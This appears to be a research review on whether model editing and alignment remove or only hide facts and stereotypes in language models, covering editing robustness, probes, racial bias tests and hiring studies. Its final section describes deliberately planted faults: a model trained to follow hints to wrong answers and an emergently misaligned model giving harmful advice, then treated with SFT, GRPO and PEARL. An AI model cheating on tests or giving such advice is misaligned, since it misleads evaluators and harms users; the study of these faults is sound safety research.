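Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, an edit that makes the model answer "Paris" may only suppress "Seattle", which would still be stored in the weights.

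Overriding would also explain why the choice of layer matters so much more than the choice of fact. Oskin (2026, *Through the Looking Glass*) measured how well a vector written into a small model survives until the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. Edits to GPT-J's final layer probably fail instead because a change made there, at the subject's name, comes too late for attention to copy it to the end of the prompt.

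Tracing may also be too unstable to guide an edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris with three wordings. The results pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts about one fact are only an illustration, and the results fell in roughly the same region, but ROME needs a single layer.

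Patching may also fail to show where an association is stored. A restored vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so the layer where the answer recovers may only be passing the information along. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* and swap weights instead of activations to avoid the problem.

The size of the gap depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Dream's tracing effects faded after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working over a much wider range, as one would expect if edits can override facts from other layers.

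Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted a method for training aligned models so that it finds the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as aligning the full model. A successful edit is therefore almost no evidence that the edited location held the behaviour, unless edits at random locations of the same size do clearly worse. Much of the earlier research did not make this comparison.

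### How well edits hold up

An edit might be useful even if nobody knows why it works, but reported success rates depend heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied each edit to its own fresh copy of a model and scored it twice, once in the usual way and once under conditions closer to real use.

| Method | Usual score | Realistic score | Realistic score, reworded question |
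|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.560 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.411 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.450 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.328 |

These figures are for one chat model and a question set called QAEdit. MEMIT spreads ROME's change over several layers so that it can make many edits at once, and MEND trains a second network to compute the changes. On the false statements that Meng and colleagues used, ROME's score fell less, from 0.996 to 0.836. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on the questions, but there is a drop on every dataset in the comparison. Plain fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on a theory of where facts are stored, did slightly better than ROME on QAEdit.

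Making many edits is harder still, because each one disturbs overlapping keys. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent this. It collects the keys of facts that should stay the same and allows only changes that have no effect on them. In the 2-by-2 example, protecting (1,1) leads to the second matrix, which disturbs only (0,1). Protecting both (1,1) and (0,1) leaves no possible edit. A real layer can accommodate far more protected keys and edits, but still a limited number.

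Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main results. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.3% of cases, up from 7.8%. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also scored above 99%. AlphaEdit did not fully protect facts about similar subjects, for which the Llama model's correct answers fell from 89.5% to 69.0%.

They also ran tests beyond the original ones, in which AlphaEdit scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the running total, which probably makes the method's calculations wrong. On Phi-3 the score was 49%, but it had been 46% before any editing. The test measures which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so both Phi-3 scores are close to chance, and they may reflect a problem with the scoring more than with AlphaEdit.

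After 5,000 edits, all four models in the longer test scored between 48% and 49%, which by the same reading suggests they had lost most of their ability to tell the new answers from the old ones. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 98%, for reasons Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish, but the smaller Llama model and GPT-2 XL hadn't recovered at all. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, and it also became worse at handling requests it should refuse.

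Even at 2,000 edits, where the probabilities looked excellent, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, which a developer who checked only the probabilities would have missed. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the original program for generating text, but the incoherence persisted after they worked around it. They couldn't determine whether another fault or the editing itself caused it.

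### Competing accounts of storage

Researchers still disagree about where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues gave the simplest account, that facts are stored in a few feed-forward networks in the middle layers. Such networks can store facts. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built some by formula to hold a chosen set of facts. In a one-layer model, they could replace the whole network with one holding different facts and get the new answers, while the loss on other text rose by only about 3%. When they changed a tenth of the facts, replacing the network scored twice as well as ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. But a one-layer model has few other places to store a fact, so the experiment can't show how a model with dozens of layers distributes facts among them.

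On a second account, attention helps store associations as well as copy them. Nief and colleagues tested this by training four models on invented facts, such as which actors had appeared together in a film that doesn't exist. They used 1,000 such facts and about 10,000 short texts. They then ran each model with its weights from before the training, switched in the new weights for chosen tokens and parts of the network, and checked whether the right actor was among the five most probable next tokens.

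Using the new weights only at the tokens of the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly matched the accuracy of the fully trained model. Using them everywhere except those two points gave accuracy close to zero. In some cases, either point was enough by itself. So the model can attach the fact to the name as it processes the name, as Meng and colleagues proposed, or look the fact up just before answering.

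Nief and colleagues compared two trained models to see which parts do the late lookup. One had learned the relevant facts in both directions, and the other had seen the same kind of sentence but only in the direction that wouldn't help. Moving the feed-forward networks and the attention mechanism's output matrix from the first model to the second at the last token restored most of the ability in Gemma and Llama 3. The output matrix converts what attention has gathered into a form the rest of the network can use, and leaving it out reduced accuracy by 29%. The useful feed-forward networks were in the last quarter of the model, not the middle.

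The late lookup was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3. Meng and colleagues did most of their tracing in GPT-2 XL, so their account may describe older models better than newer ones. However, Nief and colleagues studied facts from fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found much easier to remove than facts from pretraining. When Nief and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films instead of templates, each route was weaker by itself, but the two together still recovered nearly everything.

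The third account is that the location depends on what the model learned. Ramnauth and Scassellati (July 2026) compared five kinds of learning in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, with 25 invented items for each. They trained LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, either in all 32 layers or only in an early, middle or late block of eight. They then measured how well the model answered new versions of the training questions, how well it transferred the lesson to new uses, and whether it avoided using the lesson where it didn't apply.

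| What the model learned | Best block | Training questions, block / all layers | New uses, block / all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known idea | Early | 97% / 100% | 41% / 85% |
| A fact | Late | 52% / 90% | 63% / 82% |
| A rule about when to act in a certain way | Middle | 88% / 94% | 90% / 94% |
| A cause and its effect | Middle | 99% / 100% | 68% / 80% |
| A procedure with several steps | Middle | 76% / 83% | 62% / 69% |

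For facts, the early block scored only 32% on the training questions and 20% on new uses. The rule about how to act was less concentrated in one place. Late layers learned the action slightly better than middle ones (93% compared with 88%) but were much worse at withholding it (64% compared with 86%). Giving the single blocks as much total capacity as the full set of layers left these patterns mostly unchanged.

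Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the tests on four more model families. In all five families, facts transferred better from late layers than from early ones, and middle layers were better than late ones at holding back. But differences between models explained more of the variation in the results (34%) than the kind of learning did (25%), so a map of one model's layers would be a poor guide to another's.

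The experiment shows where a model can most easily learn something new, which may not be where it stores what it has already learned. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge this. The third account still looks the most plausible to date, though it is also the hardest to refute because it predicts less. It allows simple facts to depend mostly on feed-forward networks in some models and on the late lookup in others.

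### What a single neuron does

An association stored across many layers could still be easy to edit if each neuron represented one concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with about as few feed-forward neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break activations into more understandable pieces, called features. Researchers trained them because, for years, most assumed that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

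Even if every neuron had only one function, many neurons could share the same function. For example, a thousand neurons might each do nothing except make insults slightly more likely, and editing one of them would have almost no effect. The toxicity experiments with DPO look more like this, because the effect was spread over about half the neurons.

The number of neurons that matter also depends on how they are counted. Oskin studied a small model in which some components raise the score of the predicted token and others lower it. If both kinds are counted by the absolute size of their effects, a single prediction depends on thousands of components. Once opposing effects cancel, 53 components account for 90% of the prediction, and eight are enough to produce the same token when Oskin switches off every other component at that position. Those eight still rely on computation at earlier layers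 and tokens. In twelve models that other people had trained, a prediction traced all the way back drew on between 1% and 3% of the model.

Oskin also wrote a new association into one spare neuron, which moved the target word from 578th place to first. The loss on other text rose by 0.25%, about a fortieth of the increase from a rank-one edit that moved the word into the top ten. This result is promising for adding associations, but removing one is different because the old association may involve neurons that the developer hasn't found.

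### An experiment that could decide between the accounts

A researcher could train two copies of a small model on identical texts in the same order, except for the name given as the director of an invented film. Any difference between the copies would then come from that fact and its consequences. Swapping weights between the copies, one group at a time, would show which group makes one copy give the other's answer. This would locate the association more clearly than tracing does.

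If the middle feed-forward networks store the fact, swapping only those networks should exchange the two answers, and swapping everything else should leave the answers unchanged. If attention stores part of the fact, neither swap would fully produce the predicted result unless the attention weights were swapped too. To test the third account, the researcher would repeat the procedure with a stereotype and a verbal habit instead of the film, and check whether the weights that determine the output are in a different place.

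The experiment would need random groups of the same size for comparison, because of what Wang and Veitch found. It should also plant the fact during pretraining, since facts learned in fine-tuning may be unusually superficial. Some questions should require combining the fact with another, or the researcher may find only the weights behind one phrasing.

### From facts to stereotypes and habits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts with a named subject and one right answer, and the methods depend on both. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject and measures the probability of a single token. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. A goblin metaphor has no such subject, since it can turn up in an answer about spreadsheets or tax law, and no particular token has to come next. A stereotype may have a subject, such as "professor", but it consists of a slight bias in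 the model's probabilities across thousands of sentences. Changing "he" to "she" after one phrase would leave most of that bias in place.

People have also adapted these methods to associations other than facts, for example by patching activations to look for gender stereotypes. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, which have no subject such as a landmark or person to edit. It takes the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action, and uses a toolkit's default layer instead of tracing to find one. Given the results from Hase and colleagues, skipping the tracing probably does little harm. But an edit may change the model's moral judgement for one phrase and leave it the same for every other description of the same act.

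Some habits respond to very small edits. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent edit the weights of a mathematical language model to bring its answers closer to a set of reference solutions. The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the model's 1.5 billion weights, about 130,000. On one type of differential equation, the similarity score rose by 24% to 32%, but the share of correct solutions didn't change. The edits had altered how the model wrote its formulas, and an instruction in the prompt didn't have the same effect. This result is useful for correcting habits of style, though it doesn't establish that the habit was located in those weights.

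The results of editing are less predictable for more complicated behaviour. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used records of people stepping in to correct AI agents to locate the computations behind the agents' mistakes. It then compared editing those locations with training the model to imitate the corrections, in five model families. Editing succeeded consistently in one case. None of the low-compute measurements tested predicted which approach would do better, and the outcome could differ even between random seeds of the same model.

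## Testing whether an association is gone or hidden

A developer can use six tests to check whether a model that no longer gives an unwanted answer still holds the association behind it. The first four require only prompts, while the last two require access to the model's activations. The example in the table is a model trained to stop linking Black people with crime.

| Test | Example | Sign of the association | No sign of it |
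|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Ask whether Black people are more likely to be criminals | The training hasn't even suppressed the answer | The model rejects the claim, but may still act on it |
| Ask indirectly | Have it match names with "guilty" and "innocent" | The model still links the words, which may or may not affect its decisions | The link is gone from this task, or the model recognised the test |
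| Change the task | Have it write a crime story or assess a tenant | The training worked only for some formats | The result holds for the formats tried |
| Change the system prompt | Repeat the tests with the default prompt, an empty one and the product's own | The training worked only under some prompts | The result holds for the prompts tried |
| Read the activations | Use a probe to look for race while the model reads an application | The information is there, but the model may not use it | This probe can't find it, though another might |
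| Intervene on the activations | Neutralise the direction for race and see whether the decisions change | The model was using that information | The model wasn't using that direction, but may use another |

As with the goblins, each test needs a baseline from before the training. It also helps to vary the system prompt, which is easy to forget, because the owl preference passed on through numbers showed under some prompts and not others.

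### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's behaviour. It may detect a word in the prompt, as probably happened in some of the white bear readings, or memorise which words belong to which class. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for memorisation, in which researchers train a second probe on randomly labelled words. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first one's accuracy isn't evidence that the model represents the concept.

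Even a sound probe shows only that the information is available. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model used the information that a probe for truth relied on. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features once by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in them. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

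Switching off features on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features were switched off. Switching off features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, and switching off random features changed 1%. The shared features had a larger effect partly because the researchers chose them for the answer's sensitivity to them. The difference was also smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% compared with 8.5%). But the two lists overlapped so little that a developer can't assume a probe's direction is the one the model uses.

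The opposite mistake is to conclude that information is absent because an intervention failed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out that a layer can hold information in a form that steering is unlikely to affect. The choice of direction also matters. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Steering with these probes worked much better, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So a developer whose first intervention has no effect should try other directions before deciding that the model doesn't use the concept.

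### Racial stereotypes before and after alignment

Sun and colleagues ran most of these tests on racial stereotypes in Llama 3, comparing the base models with the aligned versions, which had been through fine-tuning and preference training. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. In the explicit prompt, the model says whether it agrees with a statement that pairs two objects, such as a walkman and a grenade, with "black" and "white". In the implicit prompt, the model pairs them itself, using each colour word once. The two prompts are similar in length, word order and response format, so that they differ mainly in how openly they test for the stereotype. Other prompts use guilt or unpleasant adjectives instead of weapons.

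In the 70B model, alignment reduced stereotyped answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them on implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 0% on the explicit prompts, because it can reject every statement, and about 50% on the implicit ones, because it has to pair the words one way or another.

The implicit score also measures how consistently the model prefers the stereotyped answer, not how strongly. Sun and colleagues had the model give its most probable answer every time, so a prompt where it chose "black" for "grenade" with a probability of 0.51 would count as fully stereotyped. The rise to 91.4% therefore means that the model preferred the stereotyped answer on more prompts, though each preference may have been weak or strong.

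"Black" and "white" can refer to race or colour, and the aligned model seems to have interpreted the words as colours. When prompted to treat them purely as colours, it gave stereotyped pairings 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the rate fell to 38.5%, a slight tendency against the stereotype.

To check this reading inside a model, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B and used activation patching. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question that asks whether a placeholder word refers to race or color. They then measured how much each answer's probability changed, averaged over the layers from which they took the activations:

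$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means that the activations pushed the model towards answering "color", and a negative one that they pushed it towards "race".

| Words in the implicit prompt | Stereotyped pairings, aligned 70B | Race-blind score, aligned 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 |
| The same, described as colours | 93.6% | 0.189 |
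| Names | 38.5% | −0.345 |

The base model's scores were all between −0.1 and 0, so it didn't lean strongly towards either meaning. Sun and colleagues also had the 70B models describe their own activations in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74% less often than the base model's.

In the last test, the researchers replaced the 8B model's activations for "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The effect was strongest in the early layers and nearly disappeared after layer 18. Fine-tuning LoRA adapters on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races worked better, lowering the rate to 42.4%.

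Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment left the stereotype in place but changed the circumstances in which the model recognises race. On this account, the model holds back the stereotyped answer only when it reads "black" as a race rather than a colour. The layer results and the names both fit this explanation. If it is right, training a model to disregard race may make it worse at detecting when an answer could be racist.

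But the evidence for a surviving racial stereotype is weaker than the evidence about the words' meaning. Someone who pairs black with "grenade" after an instruction to think only of colours may be thinking of the colour of grenades. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever it can plausibly be interpreted as racial. That is a reasonable way to judge what a user sees, but it doesn't establish that the model links Black people with weapons. The test with names measures that link more directly, and there the aligned model didn't favour the stereotype.

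The intervention's result also fits both interpretations. Making the model read the words as races could trigger its restraint, or it could replace an association about colours with a weaker one about people. A researcher could test which is right by keeping the names, disabling the model's restraint and checking whether the stereotyped pairings return.

The choice of model is also a problem. Most of the internal evidence comes from the aligned 8B model, which gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The 8B model therefore mostly lacks the restraint that the evidence is supposed to explain. The fine-tuning did reduce the 8B model's explicit bias, to 11.5% when the researchers trained only the early layers.

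Colour can't explain every gap between direct and indirect answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) had seven models label positive and negative words "transgender" or "cisgender". The models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but in most categories they labelled more of the negative words "transgender", in both English and Spanish.

### One bias on seven tasks

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, compared seven kinds of question, up from the two that Sun and colleagues compared. Their study is the broadest test of whether changing the task brings out a hidden stereotype. They gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, religion and accent. Their main finding is that models avoid stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones, from which they conclude that alignment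 has redirected the bias instead of removing it.

The explicit tasks ask the model to choose between two people, or to judge which of two sentences about them is more plausible. The implicit tasks include filling a blank, completing a sentence and continuing a story. The main measure is the stereotype score:

$$SS = \frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{prompts answered}}$$

The paper's own results contradict the headline for most of the models.

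| Model | Score on decisions | Decisions answered, of 2,478 | Average, explicit tasks | Average, implicit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.00 | 1,227 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.00 | 1,361 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 1.00 | 366 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, reasoning | 1.00 | 402 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 1,026 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.00 | 136 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
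| Kimi-K2 | 1.00 | 256 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Four of the seven models were more stereotyped on the explicit tasks. On the decision questions, the most explicit task, models chose the stereotyped option nearly every time. The largest gap that Kumar and colleagues highlight is 0.43, for GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 1.00 on decisions and 0.57 on sentence completion. This is the opposite of what the headline suggests. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the headline better, scoring 0.16 on the plausibility questions and 0.87 on sentence completion.

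Kumar and colleagues argue that refusals explain the pattern, since models refused an average of 16.1% of decision questions and 9.7% of sentence completions. But the score leaves out refusals, so a model that refused 99 questions and gave one stereotyped answer would score 1.00, the same as a model that gave 100 stereotyped answers. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-OSS-120B both score 1.00, but GPT-5.4-nano gave stereotyped answers to about 55% of all 2,478 decision questions and GPT-OSS-120B to about 5%.

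The seven models together have scored answers for about 28% of the decision questions, and refusals also account for only part of the missing answers. The others must include off-topic replies, repeated prompts or questions that some models never received, and these have very different implications for how biased a model is.

Some of the tasks measure knowledge of stereotypes as much as bias. In the association task, the model must assign people to roles "based on common societal perceptions", so a model that follows the instruction will give the stereotype. The fill-in-the-blank task requires the "most contextually logical" choice, and every model scored about 0.99 on it. A well-informed model would know which caste Indian society has traditionally treated as pure. The paper also treats 0.5 as neutral throughout, but the story task has three options, one of them stereotyped, so random choice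 would score 0.33.

The study's best evidence for uneven alignment comes from comparing negative and positive descriptions within the fill-in-the-blank task. For race, models refused 13.6% of prompts with negative descriptions and 3.4% of those with positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. The negative and positive prompts have the same format, so the models must be responding to how harmful the description sounds. They rarely refuse to call a Brahmin pure, although that depends on much the same hierarchy as calling a Dalit polluted.

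All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor that could benefit from a finding that ordinary audits miss hidden bias. This is a good reason to check the study's numbers, but not enough to dismiss them. The study shows that scores on one task don't reliably predict scores on another, but it didn't test any base models, so it can't show what alignment changed.

### What implicit tests measure

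Bai, Wang and colleagues introduced the word-pairing test for chatbots in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into categories. A chatbot has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers counted its word pairings instead. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

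One objection is that such a result may reflect little more than which words appear together in English. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar view of the human test, that implicit bias comes from automatically learning which concepts occur together. A language model that has picked up such a pattern has still learned an association. But the model may be unable to reason with it, as the experiment with the invented city of Copperton showed, and a word-pairing test can't reveal whether the model can do so.

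Forced choice adds to the problem because a model that must give one word to each group can't answer that neither fits. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 judge one person at a time instead of comparing two, its decisions were less biased. The word associations were weaker with African and Arab names than with the words "black" and "white", and disappeared with Asian and Hispanic names.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the pairings predict decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which one on weddings. GPT-4 made the pairings and the decisions in the same prompt. Each extra point on the bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a score of 1 would mean a 73% chance of a stereotyped decision.

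The design weakens this result because GPT-4's own word pairings were already in the context when it made its decision, and language models tend to continue patterns they have started. The correlation may exist because one stereotyped answer leads to another, rather than because both come from the same association. Running the tasks in separate conversations would avoid this, but then there would be no natural way to pair a single model's results across the tasks.

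Comparing many models is another way to test whether word associations predict behaviour. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models a word test for altruism and a set of choices between helping themselves and helping others. The two results were weakly correlated, at 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57). This doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, especially since 42% of the models scored close to the maximum on the word test. Because the study tested altruism, it provides little evidence about race.

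*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The short tests, such as asking whom a pronoun refers to, differed from word-pairing tests but were similarly artificial. Using them to choose the least biased of seven models worked no better than choosing at random. The results of the realistic tasks mostly didn't agree with each other either, so a developer can't fix the problem by replacing an artificial test with just any realistic one.

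### Evidence from decisions

Some indirect tests detect differences that direct questions miss. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) had GPT-4o play characters from different social groups and choose each character's actions. The choices differed significantly by group in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 1 of 12 when the researchers asked about the groups directly. But a model may portray groups differently in a simulation without treating real people differently.

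Hiring is a better test of that, and the results contradict the word pairings. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models pairs of résumés for 177 occupations, each stating the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Other things equal, aligned models chose Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates and women 13% more often than men, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

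In ten comparisons of aligned models with their base versions, alignment increased the advantage of Black candidates by 413%. The percentage is large partly because the base models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and alignment also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, but the direction is clear. Sun and colleagues found that alignment made pairings of "black" with negative words more common, so anyone who expected hiring decisions to show the same pattern would have been wrong.

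The résumés stated race outright, which could explain the difference if alignment depends on recognising race. But they stated disability just as plainly, and alignment made the penalty for disabled candidates worse. Wang and colleagues suggest this has to do with the training data. In the one model family whose data they could examine, fewer examples advocated equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. So it seems that a model must both recognise a group and have learned how to respond to it.

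Tests that signal race without naming it give mixed results. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that alignment teaches models to give the unbiased answer while the biased association continues to drive their decisions. Its strongest example is research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. Several models were more likely to assign the speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. The same models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly.

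A college can also signal race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. The college changed the models' decisions. Wherever Karvonen and Marks found racial bias, it favoured Black candidates, the opposite of the bias found with dialect. Dialect may bring out stereotypes that a college doesn't, or models may recognise a college as a sign of race more easily.

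The measured bias also depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in simple hiring tests with an instruction not to discriminate. With the same instruction, adding a real company's description of its culture or telling the model to accept only the top 10% produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a job advert gave non-white candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. A company that tests a hiring model on a generic advert may therefore misjudge how biased the model will be with the company's own advert.

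Karvonen and Marks then intervened on the activations to test whether the models were using race. They took a direction $u$ for race from a separate set of artificial examples and moved every activation vector $h$ to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h - b)\,u$$

If activations along $u$ averaged 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, the edit would set the value to 2 for everyone. A second edit did the same for gender. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. The edit also reduced the bias caused by college names, which is good evidence that the models had inferred race from those names and used it.

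Sun and colleagues reduced stereotyped answers in a word-pairing task by adding race to the activations of a model that had processed "black" as a colour. Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in a hiring task by neutralising race in a model that had recognised it and used it in its decisions. The results are compatible because the two models handled race differently. A developer who added race to a hiring tool's activations could make its bias worse.

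## Testing whether a change survives further training

A model that passes every test after treatment may fail again with further training. To see which corrections last, He and colleagues planted two faults in language models, trained the faults out in several ways, and then continued the training.

### Two planted faults

The first model organism cheats at multiple-choice questions. To make it, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 questions, 80% of which began with a hint that named a wrong option. The hint might be a remark by an unnamed professor or a line of grading code. In the example answers, the reasoning starts out sound, mentions the hint partway through and ends with the wrong option.

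The second organism has no such trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment. For example, an organism of this kind replied to "Hey, I feel bored" by suggesting taking expired medicines. GPT-4o-mini rated 29.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight open-ended questions as harmful.

The study measures three things: how rare the fault is right after treatment (immediate suppression), how rare it stays under further training (durability), and how well the model still answers ordinary questions (general ability). For the first organism, the cheating rate is

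$$\frac{\text{questions answered correctly without the hint but with the planted option with it}}{\text{questions answered correctly without the hint}}$$

A low cheating rate can be misleading by itself. Gradient ascent reduced the rate to 0.6% in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, but the model had stopped giving useful answers to questions with hints and got only 0.7% of them right.

### SFT, GRPO and PEARL

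For SFT, He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions with hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward scores each of them. The training program then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

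$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and the others become less probable. Many older methods estimate the expected score with a second network, which is typically as large as the model itself, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO uses the group's average instead.

In the cheating experiment, the model wrote four answers per question. The right option earned a reward of 1, the planted one −1 and anything else −0.2. If three answers cheat and one is right, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four cheat or all four are right, the rewards are identical and there is no difference to learn from, so GRPO has little effect on a model that nearly always cheats or hardly ever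 does.

He and colleagues designed Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) to keep the practice useful after the model has learned to start well. It applies the lesson from shallow safety training, that a model needs practice at recovering from a bad beginning:

1. The organism answers each training question 50 times, and the program saves the answers that cheat.
2. The program cuts a saved answer at a random point, up to 256 tokens in.
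3. The model under treatment continues from the cut four times, and the reward scores only what it adds.
4. The program compares those four continuations with each other and updates the weights.

For each question, the model also writes a group of answers from scratch, as in GRPO. The model might have to continue from "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)" and earn a reward for getting back to the right option.

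### How much of the cheating came back

He and colleagues then trained each treated copy of GPT-OSS-20B either on the cheating examples again or on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

| Cheating rate | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| After treatment | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
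| After 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples instead | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

SFT and GRPO were about equally fragile, while PEARL held up better in both tests. PEARL didn't reduce general ability either. The PEARL model got 58.7% of questions right without hints, compared with 57.5% for GPT-OSS-20B before anyone planted the fault.

Bad beginnings alone don't explain PEARL's advantage. He et al. also used SFT to train a model on answers that start badly and then recover. After further training on 2,000 examples of cheating, that model cheated 35.4% of the time. The model seems to need practice producing its own recoveries, not just examples of someone else's.

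The baseline for these figures is the original GPT-OSS-20B, which followed hints 26.1% of the time before the fine-tuning. The PEARL model cheated less than that even after training on 2,000 examples of cheating. After the unrelated training, all three models cheated less than half as often as the original.

Results on Qwen3-4B were different. GRPO alone left the cheating rate at 74.8%, slightly above the organism's 71.9%, and accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He et al. attribute the collapse to groups with too little variation. A round of SFT before GRPO reduced cheating to 1.3%, but accuracy was still only 40.8%. Oddly, training the collapsed model on the unrelated reasoning data repaired it, lowering cheating to 5.2% and raising accuracy without hints to 50.8%.

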